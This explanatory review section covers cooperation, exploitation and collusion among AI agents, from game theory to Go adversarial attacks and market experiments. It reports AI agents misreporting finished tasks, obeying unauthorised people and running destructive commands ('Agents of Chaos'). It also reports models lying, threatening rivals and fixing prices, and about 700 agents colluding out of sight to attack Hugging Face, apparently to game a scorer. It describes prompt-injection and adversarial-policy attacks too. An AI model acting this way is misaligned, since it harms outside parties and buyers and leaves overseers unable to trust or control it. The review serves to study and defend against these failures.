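Later results do not support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. In CoopEval, newer models defected whether or not they reasoned first. In tests by Cobben and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated more than the older GPT-4o and Llama. More likely, reasoning helps a model pursue whatever it takes its goal to be, and its training and prompt determine that goal. This would fit Leibo and colleagues' finding that larger networks became better at cooperation in one game and at aggression in another.

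### Whether good conduct carries over

Scores from one test poorly predict scores from another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed more than any other model in the public goods game and cooperated in 84 per cent of the high-stakes prisoner's dilemmas, but it cooperated little in the green production game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in most of the high-stakes prisoner's dilemmas but nearly always defected in CoopEval, which hid the familiar names of the actions and told the models to maximise their own points. A user's instruction may therefore be enough to override a model's tendency to cooperate.

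A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. Cobben and colleagues used another model to search the reasoning of ten models for signs of such recognition, and found them in 0.34 per cent of cases on average, with no model above 2 per cent. The low rate is reassuring about the benchmark, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A model can also learn from its training data that cooperation is the approved answer to a story about an arms race, but fail to see the same dilemma in a dispute over server time.

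### Whether cooperative agents survive

Even if training works, competition may eliminate the cooperative agents it produces. Suppose some agents always cooperate and the rest always defect, and each meets a random partner for one round of the prisoner's dilemma. If 90 per cent cooperate, a cooperator averages 1.8 and a defector 2.8. Defectors average 1 more than cooperators whatever the mix, so if users switch to the agents that earn more, the cooperators disappear. Guilt does not prevent this, because it changes the agent's preferences but not the user's earnings.

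Firms choosing which agents to deploy face the same problem. A firm whose rivals use unconditional cooperators can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by deploying a defector. A developer that supplies both sides has reason to prefer cooperation because its customers then average 2 instead of 1. But each customer still gains by telling its own agent to defect.

Conditional cooperators can do better. Suppose partners stay together, each round has an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, and the conditional cooperators use a grim trigger. The table gives an agent's expected total payoff.

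| | Partner cooperates conditionally | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates conditionally | 10 | 4 |
| Agent always defects | 7 | 5 |

Conditional cooperators lose a little to defectors but gain more from each other. Once they make up more than a quarter of the population, they earn more on average than defectors and so spread. A smaller group can also spread if its members meet each other more often than they would by chance. When almost all the population defects, more than one in six of the cooperators' encounters must be with each other. None of this works if the chance of another round is below 1/2.

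Agents that cooperate unconditionally can undermine this protection. As long as everyone cooperates, they earn the same 10 as conditional cooperators, so nothing stops their numbers from growing. But a defector earns 15 against an unconditional cooperator and 7 against a conditional one, so it does better than the cooperators if fewer than five eighths of them are conditional. A developer that trains its agents to cooperate unconditionally may therefore make defection more profitable for others.

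By this standard, the deontological model that Tennant and colleagues trained is more promising than the utilitarian one, and so are agents trained with Advantage Alignment, which lost little to greedy partners. But the deontological rule gives an agent no reason to forgive a defection. If two agents each copy the other's last move and one defects by mistake, they take turns exploiting each other and average a payoff of 1.5 per round instead of 2.

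Conditional cooperation also depends on recognising defection. In a matrix game, the prompt states what the partner did, but the agents in Anthropic's turf war had to judge this for themselves, and they retaliated against rivals that were only following instructions. Training agents to punish defectors could cause more such conflicts unless they also learn to distinguish defectors from agents with different instructions.

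## Resistance to agents that exploit or mislead

Conditional cooperation protects an agent against partners that openly defect. But an opponent can look for situations that the agent misjudges, or feed it false information, so that the agent acts against its own goal before it notices any defection.

### A choice among noisy options

In Manheim's model of adversarial goal poisoning, the victim wants the option with the highest true value but sees only a measurement of each option, and some measurements are noisier than others. The opponent wants the victim to do badly and knows which measurements are noisy. It can succeed without falsifying any of them if it can influence which options the victim considers.

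Suppose one option is worth 3 and the victim measures it exactly. The opponent adds ten worthless options, whose measured values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5. Each has only a 27 per cent chance of scoring above 3, but there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one does, and the highest of the ten scores averages about 7.7. A victim that picks the option with the highest score therefore nearly always picks a worthless one, and its choice is worth 0.12 on average instead of 3.

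A satisficing victim, which chooses at random among all the options that score at least 3, does better but still finds the good one only 32 per cent of the time. Measuring the winning option again helps more, because a worthless option's second score falls below 3 in 73 per cent of cases.

The victim can also discount noisy scores. If it expects true values to vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, then by Bayes' rule it should multiply each noisy score by 2² / (2² + 5²), or about 0.14. A score of 7.7 then counts as only 1.1, and the victim chooses the good option. This works if the victim knows how noisy each measurement is, but in Manheim's model the opponent, not the victim, has this information.

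### Policies trained to beat one victim

Manheim notes that a chess program may learn to choose the openings in which a particular opponent is weakest. An adversarial policy extends this idea to the whole game. The attacker trains an agent solely to beat a frozen copy of the victim, which the agent can do without becoming good at the game.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversarial agents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The attackers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. KataGo looks ahead before each move and plays better with more search. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

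The researchers' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then repeated the attack after adding a rule that prevented such passes.

The second adversary was trained with 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo and exploited a different weakness. It induced KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. This cyclic attack won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps and 72 per cent at 10 million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

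Human amateurs beat both adversaries, even though the adversaries beat KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. Go players therefore can't be ranked on a single scale where the stronger player always wins.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program run by other people. An attacker may therefore be able to develop an attack on a public system and use it against a private one. The adversary itself was less successful against other programs, winning only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

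KataGo learned by self-play, and strong players rarely create rings of this kind. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later tests, KataGo's developer David Wu explains that the program therefore has too little data to learn these positions well. Its knowledge of ordinary fights between groups of stones does not carry over to them. A program can become superhuman by playing well in the positions that good opponents produce, but an attacker can steer the game into other positions.

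Language models have similar weaknesses. Piche and colleagues found that agents trained against either GPT-OSS-120B or GPT-5 nano learned to exploit that model. Both models ran with low reasoning effort, so the experiments do not show how well they would have resisted exploitation at higher effort.

### Three attempts to defend a Go program

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, a KataGo network using only 32 search steps won all 50 test games against the original cyclic adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same network when the network used 4,096 search steps.

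Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo that had this defence and tested two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

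| Defended program | Attack | Program's search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on more attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
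| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from taking its compensation. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the rule. He suspects the network had overgeneralised because the rule almost never matters.

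All of the defences increased the compute needed for a successful attack, and a separately trained adversary struggled to beat the program that went through nine rounds when that program used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding it. But the defended programs did not generalise from one cyclic attack to the next, even though the differences hardly matter to a human player. Wu's explanation is that cyclic positions vary in so many ways, such as the size of the ring and what is inside it, that each adversary finds one or two flaws and misses many others.

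The programs tested in these studies are now out of date. According to KataGo's update log, its main training run began switching to transformer networks in August 2026, and these are stronger than all its earlier models. Nobody seems to have published an attack on them yet. The 2024 transformer was much weaker, so its failure does not prove that the new networks are vulnerable, but it gives no reason to expect that switching to transformers has by itself fixed the problem.

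### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training raises an agent's average payoff against the opponents it meets. Minimax training instead raises its payoff against the worst opponent it could meet:

maximise over the agent's policy π: the minimum over opponents σ of V(π, σ)

Here V is the agent's expected payoff. In practice, the designer approximates this with a loop:

1. Freeze the agent and train an opponent to do as much damage to it as possible.
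2. Freeze the opponent and train the agent against it, mixing in ordinary games so that the agent keeps its general skill.
3. Repeat until no new opponent can lower the agent's payoff.

The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go followed this pattern, and the defender played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary.

In a two-player game with directly opposed interests, an exact solution guarantees the agent at least the value of the game against any opponent. The methods for safe exploitation described earlier start from this guarantee and give up a controlled part of it. But the guarantee depends on the first step finding the worst opponent. If the search misses that opponent, the agent may be as exploitable as before. The search also takes most of the computation. In Go, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

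Guarding against the worst case often requires an agent to be unpredictable, which language models do poorly. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests six models in matching pennies with unequal prizes, where each player should choose at random with particular probabilities. An opponent fitted to half of a model's answers, then tested on the other half, earned 16 to 56 per cent more than it would have in equilibrium. When the models had access to a randomiser, the opponent's gain fell to between −1.5 and 14 per cent. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the most predictable model, it fell from 56 to 14 per cent. These analyses are exploratory because they were defined after the models' replies had been read, but they suggest that a simple tool can remove much of this weakness.

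Developers can also train a language model alongside an attacker that writes prompts to get around its safeguards. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports tests of this training against several adaptive attacks. For a Qwen model, the training reduced the success rates of two methods that write readable prompts from 45 to 7 per cent and from 49 to 10 per cent. A third method, which the training did not mainly aim to resist, still succeeded 25 per cent of the time, down from 62 per cent.

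An attacker who can adapt has an advantage over any defence that tries to recognise harmful text. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an agent reads text from an outsider, such as a web page, and treats it as an instruction. Its automated attacker keeps rewording the text until an attack succeeds. A developer can train a detector on these attacks, but the attacker can then run the same search against the new detector. The defences that held up best instead limited where the inputs to the agent's tools could come from, so that an outsider's message could not supply, for example, the address the agent sends a file to.

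### Building a population of opponents

An agent trained against only the latest opponent can also cycle through the same policies without becoming any less exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always throws rock loses to paper, so it learns paper, then scissors, and then rock again, with each new policy beating the last.

In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which avoid this by keeping the old policies:

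1. Start with one or a few policies for each side.
2. Play every policy on one side against every policy on the other, and put the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game and solve it, usually for a Nash equilibrium. The solution gives the probability with which each side should use each policy.
4. For each side, train a new policy that is a best response to the other side's mixture, and add it to the population.
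5. Repeat until no new policy does better than the existing mixture.

If both sides start with only rock, the best response is paper. Once paper is added, the equilibrium is for both sides to play paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three throws available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No throw does better than break even on average against that mixture, so the process stops.

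If the game is finite and every best response is exact, PSRO ends in a Nash equilibrium of the full game. When the players' interests are directly opposed, no opponent can exploit the resulting mixture of policies. However, PSRO may first have to add a very large number of policies, and each one can require a full training run. The payoff table also grows quickly, since 20 policies on each side make 400 pairings. In a game as large as Go, the best responses come from reinforcement learning and are only approximate, so PSRO may stop while an attack remains undiscovered.

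Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest PSRO as a possible remedy for Go programs, but neither group tested it, and Tseng and colleagues' results give some reason for caution. After nine rounds, their defender could still beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, so it failed because it met variants it had not seen, not because it forgot old attacks. All nine adversaries used cyclic attacks, and a population of similar opponents would leave the same gap. PSRO would help only if its best responses were more varied, or numerous enough for the defender to learn the general pattern.

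### Group decisions with faulty members

A designer can have several agents decide together under a rule that works even if some are faulty or dishonest. This is an alternative to making each agent hard to fool.

Suppose five agents estimate how many hours a job will take. Four honest agents say 9, 10, 11 and 12, and a dishonest one says 1,000. The average is about 208, but the median is 11. With an odd number of reports, the median always falls within the range of the honest ones if fewer than half of the agents are dishonest. A majority vote gives a similar guarantee when all the honest agents agree, because a dishonest minority cannot outvote them.

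Both rules need a trusted party to count the reports. Without one, the agents have to exchange messages, and a dishonest agent can send different messages to different agents. Suppose agent A tells B and C whether to release a program. B hears "release" from A, but C tells B that A said "hold". B cannot tell whether C is lying or A sent different messages. If B always follows A, a dishonest A can make B release while C holds. If B does not always follow A, a dishonest C can stop B from following an honest A.

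Adding a fourth agent, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each tell the others what A said, and each follows the majority of the three messages it has. If A honestly says "release" and D lies, B and C each have two "release" messages and one "hold", so they agree on "release". If A says "release" to B and C but "hold" to D, all three still have two "release" messages and agree on "release".

Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* members that may behave in any way. Tolerating one dishonest member therefore takes four agents, and tolerating two takes seven. The agents also need *f* + 1 rounds of messages in the worst case. Digital signatures remove the need for the extra members because one agent can no longer misreport what another said, but someone must issue the signatures and keep them secure.

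A group that is guaranteed to agree can still agree on the wrong answer. Suppose seven honest agents each judge a program correctly 90 per cent of the time and make independent errors. A majority vote is then wrong only 0.3 per cent of the time. If two of the seven always vote for the wrong answer, the error rate rises to 8 per cent, because two honest mistakes are then enough to give the wrong answer a majority. If the honest agents are copies of one model and all make the same mistakes, the group is wrong at least 10 per cent of the time even without a dishonest member. An attacker that can join under many false names, as in the auctions described earlier, can exceed whatever share of faulty members the designer planned for.

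### Trusting liars and following majorities

In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic tested whether language models could notice an unreliable source without being warned that there might be one. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it could not observe. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision.

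The overlaps made it possible to catch the liar, since its reports would eventually contradict the honest ones. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One averaged all the reports, and the other used a basic form of fault tolerance, dropping a scout as soon as its reports contradicted those of two others. Newer models closed more of the gap between trusting every scout and knowing which one lied. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

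A second experiment tested the opposite problem. In a hidden profile task, the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice, while the facts that would correct it are spread among the members. Suppose four agents are hiring. All of them know the same three points in favour of candidate X, and each knows a different point in favour of candidate Y. Each agent sees three points for X and one for Y, but together they have four for Y and three for X.

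Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss such cases and then vote, in 400 trials per model. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups built on the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from choosing between the two options at random. For a group to succeed, an agent has to realise that its own fact matters and mention it, and the others have to give that fact weight even though it contradicts what they all seem to believe.

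Fault-tolerant voting would not help with this task, because agents who voted before sharing their facts would all honestly choose the wrong candidate. A rule that discounts anyone who disagrees with the rest could make matters worse, because the dissenter has the missing evidence. The liar in the first experiment also disagreed with the rest, and an agent can tell a liar from an informed dissenter only by examining the evidence or the source's record.

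Mythos 5 did best on both tasks, so greater capability seems to have helped it both doubt a liar and listen to a dissenter. However, the scouts followed a script, whereas a capable liar could keep its reports consistent with the others' until an important decision, or lie only about facts that no other scout could see.

### Two weeks of attacks on working agents

Controlled tasks leave out much of what makes a deployed agent vulnerable, such as its email account and the strangers who can write to it. In February 2026, for *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler, Manheim and colleagues ran six agents on isolated virtual machines for two weeks and invited 20 AI researchers to try to break them. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. They had persistent memory, email and a chat server, and could run commands and edit their own instructions.

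Researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, carried out destructive commands and accepted false identities. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and under repeated pressure it proposed resetting its email setup. It asked the researcher, not its owner, for confirmation and went ahead when the researcher approved. Ash lost access to its mail, and nobody had properly verified that the secret was gone.

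Some attacks failed, and the study's timeline lists four cases as defensive. The failed attacks do not offset the successful ones, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. For the same reason, Shapira and colleagues set out to show which failures were possible and did not estimate how often they would occur. The agents were also unusually exposed. OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran them, comes with advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's communication channels, but the researchers deliberately gave them that access. Many real users may ignore the same advice.

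Shapira and colleagues judge that the agents could carry out well-defined tasks but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. Better resistance to manipulation would help, but a simpler rule outside the model, allowing only the owner to approve a reset, would also have protected Ash's email.

### The cost of wariness

An agent could avoid much of this harm by distrusting everyone, but it would lose the benefits of cooperation. Safe exploitation, minimax training and PSRO all lead an agent to defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is the dominant strategy.

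Suppose that one partner in 20 always defects and the rest are honest, cooperating conditionally with a grim trigger. A screening test flags 90 per cent of the defectors and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest partners. Because honest partners are much more common, they make up 68 per cent of those flagged. If the game has an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round, the agent loses 3 by defecting against an honest partner but only 1 by cooperating with a constant defector. It should therefore cooperate even with flagged partners.

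If an exploiter can cause a larger loss, say 20 because it gains access to the agent's files, the agent should refuse flagged partners but still cooperate with the rest. Refusal becomes worthwhile at a loss of about 6.3. An agent that is equally suspicious in every situation will therefore sometimes be too trusting and sometimes too wary.

Anthropic similarly argues that making a model more sceptical would help it resist the lying scout in one of its experiments but make it more likely to dismiss a colleague with new evidence in the other. People manage this trade-off partly through institutions. Courts discount testimony from interested witnesses but protect a lone witness, and concern for their reputation discourages people from lying. Agents mostly lack such institutions, and CoopEval's results suggest that giving them records of past behaviour is not enough, since the models treated known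 cooperators worse than strangers.

The best defences in *AutoDojo* limited what a partner could do, which avoids part of the trade-off. Most flagged partners in the example above are honest, and a restriction that cut the possible loss from 20 to 5 would make it worthwhile to cooperate with them again.

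## Collusion: when cooperation between agents harms others

An agent that cooperates with reliable partners and punishes the rest is also well suited to a cartel, a group of sellers that together keep prices high. The tools that support good cooperation can therefore also support collusion that harms people or agents outside the group.

Suppose A and B in the prisoner's dilemma are sellers. Cooperating means charging a high price, and defecting means undercutting the other. The payoffs are the same as before, so the grim triggers and contracts that sustained cooperation can also keep prices high. Each seller can see whom to punish from a record of past prices. A seller that can predict its rival knows that the rival will match any price cut, so it has less reason to make one.

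Collusion differs from beneficial cooperation in who bears the loss. Suppose buyers want 10 − *p* units at price *p*, and each unit costs 2 to make. Competition drives the price down to 2. The sellers then make no profit, and the buyers get goods worth 32 more to them than they pay. If the sellers fix the price at 6, they earn 16, but the buyers' gain falls to 8. The buyers lose 24, more than the sellers gain, because some units that were worth buying at 2 go unsold. By contrast, fishing crews that agree to limit their catch bear most of the loss themselves and later benefit from a larger stock. A mechanism designed only to raise the participants' payoffs would support both the price-fixing and the catch limit.

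### The collusion index

Economists can measure how close sellers come to a perfect cartel with a collusion index:

collusion index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what the sellers would earn in equilibrium if they competed only once, and monopoly profit is what they would earn if a single owner ran them all. If competitive profit is 100, monopoly profit is 200, and the sellers earn 170, the index is (170 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.7.

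The index does not rise in proportion to the price. In the example with buyers, a price of 4 is halfway between the competitive price and the cartel's, but it yields a profit of 12 out of a possible 16, so the index is 0.75. Calculating the index also requires knowing the sellers' costs and the buyers' demand, which outsiders often don't. A high index does not show how the sellers arrived at their prices.

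### High prices without messages

Sellers can collude without talking, because each can see the others' prices and respond to them. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can learn to do this on their own. The programs used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and corrects the estimate after seeing the result. In repeated price competition, the agents consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. They punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices, unlike a grim trigger, which punishes forever. The result held with different numbers of sellers and when sellers differed in costs or demand.

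Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that two Q-learning agents can move from constant defection to cooperation. The agents share one table of estimates and remember only the last round. To see how this works, suppose that a lone defector gets 2.5 instead of 3, and that each round counts 0.6 times as much as the one before (the discount factor).

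1. After mutual defection, the table starts with an estimate of 3.5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, so both agents defect. Constant defection is really worth only 2.5, so the first estimate falls. Once it drops below 3, both agents switch to cooperating.
2. After mutual cooperation, the table starts with 4.5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating, so both agents defect again. They now alternate between the two actions. Defecting after mutual cooperation turns out to be worth about 3.4 in this cycle, so its estimate falls below 4 and both agents keep cooperating.
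3. Constant cooperation is worth 5, so the estimate of 4 rises and the agents have no reason to switch back.

The agents end up with a policy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. An agent that defected alone would gain 0.5 at once, but both agents would then defect in the next round, and it would lose 1. That loss is still 0.6 after discounting, so defecting alone leaves the agent worse off. Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to agents that occasionally experiment, and found similar behaviour in learners that use neural networks.

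The proof does not cover the usual prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gets 3. Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection for only one round, so the defector gains 1 now and loses a discounted 1 in the next round. Cooperation is stable only if the discount factor is above (3 − 2) / (2 − 1) = 1, which is impossible. If a lone defector gets 2.5 instead, the discount factor only has to be above 0.5. The proof also requires optimistic initial estimates and a shared table, which rival firms would not normally have. It shows how programs can drift into high prices, but not how often they do so in real markets.

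Some evidence from real markets comes from a study of German petrol stations, cited by Bertrand and colleagues. Pricing software based on machine learning spread among the stations after 2017, and those that adopted it increased their profit margins only if competitors had adopted it too. If the software had merely helped each station predict demand, a station with no competitors using it should also have gained.

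High prices can arise without punishment. *More on algorithmic culture* quotes a theoretical result about no-regret algorithms, which in the long run do about as well as the best fixed choice would have. If one seller uses such an algorithm and the other then chooses prices that are reasonably profitable against it, prices end up close to the monopoly level.

For example, suppose sellers A and B compete for one buyer, who will pay up to 10 each round for something that costs nothing to make. B randomly charges 4 in half the rounds and 10 in the rest, whatever A does. If A charges just under 4, it always sells and earns almost 4 per round. If it charges just under 10, it sells half the time and earns almost 5 per round on average. A therefore learns to charge almost 10 without any threat from B. The buyer pays about 7 on average, although full competition would bring the price down to zero.

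### Language models as sellers

Q-learning agents need long training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so some economists doubted that firms would use them to set prices. Language models are ready to use and can handle many kinds of market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) simulated a market in which each firm delegated its pricing to a language model. The instructions were to maximise long-term profit, and they did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was a computer. The models received past prices and their own sales but could not exchange messages.

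Pairs of models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect. Instructions that repeated the goal of long-term profit led to near-monopoly profits. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned selling more by lowering the price, though still above the competitive level. A regulator searching either version for an order to collude would have found none. The main result also held for firms that used different algorithms and, in a 2026 revision, for the newer model GPT-5.2.

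Fish and colleagues also investigated why the models kept prices high. They reset a simulation to an earlier point, replaced a model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and resumed the simulation. Prices rose substantially, so reasoning about avoiding price wars was at least one cause.

When agents can talk, they may agree on prices openly. In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through the public board where they listed their goods.

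The open agreements are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because competing sellers with equal costs should also end up charging the same price. The important figure is the gap between that price and the wholesale price, but Anthropic's post does not give it. Communication did not always help agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

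Models from other companies have also fixed prices. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes auctions in which models could chat with each other. Without being prompted to, they negotiated minimum prices and took turns at the profitable trades. The share of games rated as seriously illegal ranged from 75 per cent for Grok 4 to 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning. These models are now old, but the range suggests that training affects how readily a model colludes.

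Training that protects agents from exploitation may encourage collusion. Anderson reports that Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a business simulation called Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 without that training.

### The Hugging Face incident

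In July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed a much larger group than any in these experiments, without being asked to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had given tens of thousands of agents a task each to complete alone. About 1,200 of these supposedly isolated agents found one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days.

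Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI concludes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks at Hugging Face, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Under both explanations, the agents were trying to get a pass they had not earned, and they harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

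The agents organised themselves without assigned roles. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, who often delegated parts of the work. The group developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to keep agents from interfering with one another, but conflicts still occurred. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the group useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and told some that they had nothing to lose because the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

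Of the 533 OpenAI agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their peers and expected the research to be useful. This behaviour would have been hard to predict from games in which models play for points. Most of the newer models in CoopEval defected when no added rule made cooperation advantageous, which might have suggested that the OpenAI agents would use the group's discoveries without taking risks for it.

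Anderson points out that the group was not a random sample, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. He knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. According to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of METR's report, at least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an approved communication tool, and believes the models carried this habit into settings where they lacked the tool. In one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident, unauthorised communication did not become much more common, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were supposed to keep separate, increased sharply. If OpenAI is right, training for useful teamwork also prepared the agents to collude, and giving agents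 separate tasks does not ensure they will act separately, particularly if they share a problem and a place to leave messages.

### Published rules with sanctions

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether enforced rules could stop language models from dividing a market. In this form of Cournot competition, two firms sell the same two goods and decide how much of each to produce. The price of each good falls as its total output rises.

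The setting follows an earlier study by Lin and others, in which the price of each good was 100 minus half its total output. The firms divided the market most clearly when each could make one good at a cost of 40 per unit and the other at 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. When the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other, the prices are about 63, and each firm earns about 1,440 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper good, and makes 60 units of it, the prices rise to 70 and each earns 1,800.

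The researchers published the rules in a file they call a governance graph. It lists the states a firm can be in (active, warned, fined or suspended) and what moves it between them. One program checks the firms' output for suspicious patterns, and another applies only the penalties listed in the file. Fines start at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rise to 100 per cent for repeated violations. Firms can return to good standing if the market becomes more competitive.

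A sanction deters a purely selfish firm if

(probability of a sanction) × (cost of the sanction) ≥ (extra profit from colluding)

If collusion adds 360 to a firm's profit and has a one in four chance of being sanctioned, the sanction has to cost the firm at least 1,440 to offset the gain.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared these rules with a ban on collusion written into the models' prompts, and with no rules at all. They ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. The collusion score runs from 0 to 4, where 4 means severe collusion.

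| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Written instructions can work better in other settings. In preliminary tests after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the prompt and software used in its products. Because the software changed along with the prompt, the tests do not show how much the instructions contributed.

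The enforced rules seem to have worked by repeatedly correcting firms as well as deterring them. Firms received at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs, and the system imposed 427 fines in total. Total profit fell by about 16 per cent, but part of that drop came from the fines, so buyers may have gained less than the fall in collusion suggests.

A more serious weakness is that the score measures market division, which the enforcement program also looks for. The firms could instead keep prices high by each making less of both goods. With the numbers above, if each firm makes 35 units of the good it produces more cheaply and 25 of the other, prices are again 70, as when the firms divide the market, and each firm earns 1,550, more than in competition. But production is less specialised and less concentrated than in competition, so the collusion score is 0. The program might still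 catch this scheme, because it also checks for simultaneous changes in output and for firms whose output stays unusually similar.

The experiment included no useful cooperation, so it did not test whether the rules would suppress it. They could, because a team of coding agents that sensibly divide up the files could look as specialised as two firms dividing a market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing specialisation with its level under competition and by setting the thresholds to avoid false alarms. Applying the rules to another kind of work would require a similar baseline, and the researchers have not yet tested them elsewhere.

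### Mixing models

There is little sign so far that using different models makes collusion harder, as it might if copies collude because they reason alike. Without rules, pairs of different models in the Cournot experiment had average collusion scores between 2.93 and 3.60, compared with 2.80 to 3.20 for pairs of the same model. Fish and colleagues also found high prices when firms used different algorithms. Mixing models also removes some of the shared habits that make useful teamwork easier.

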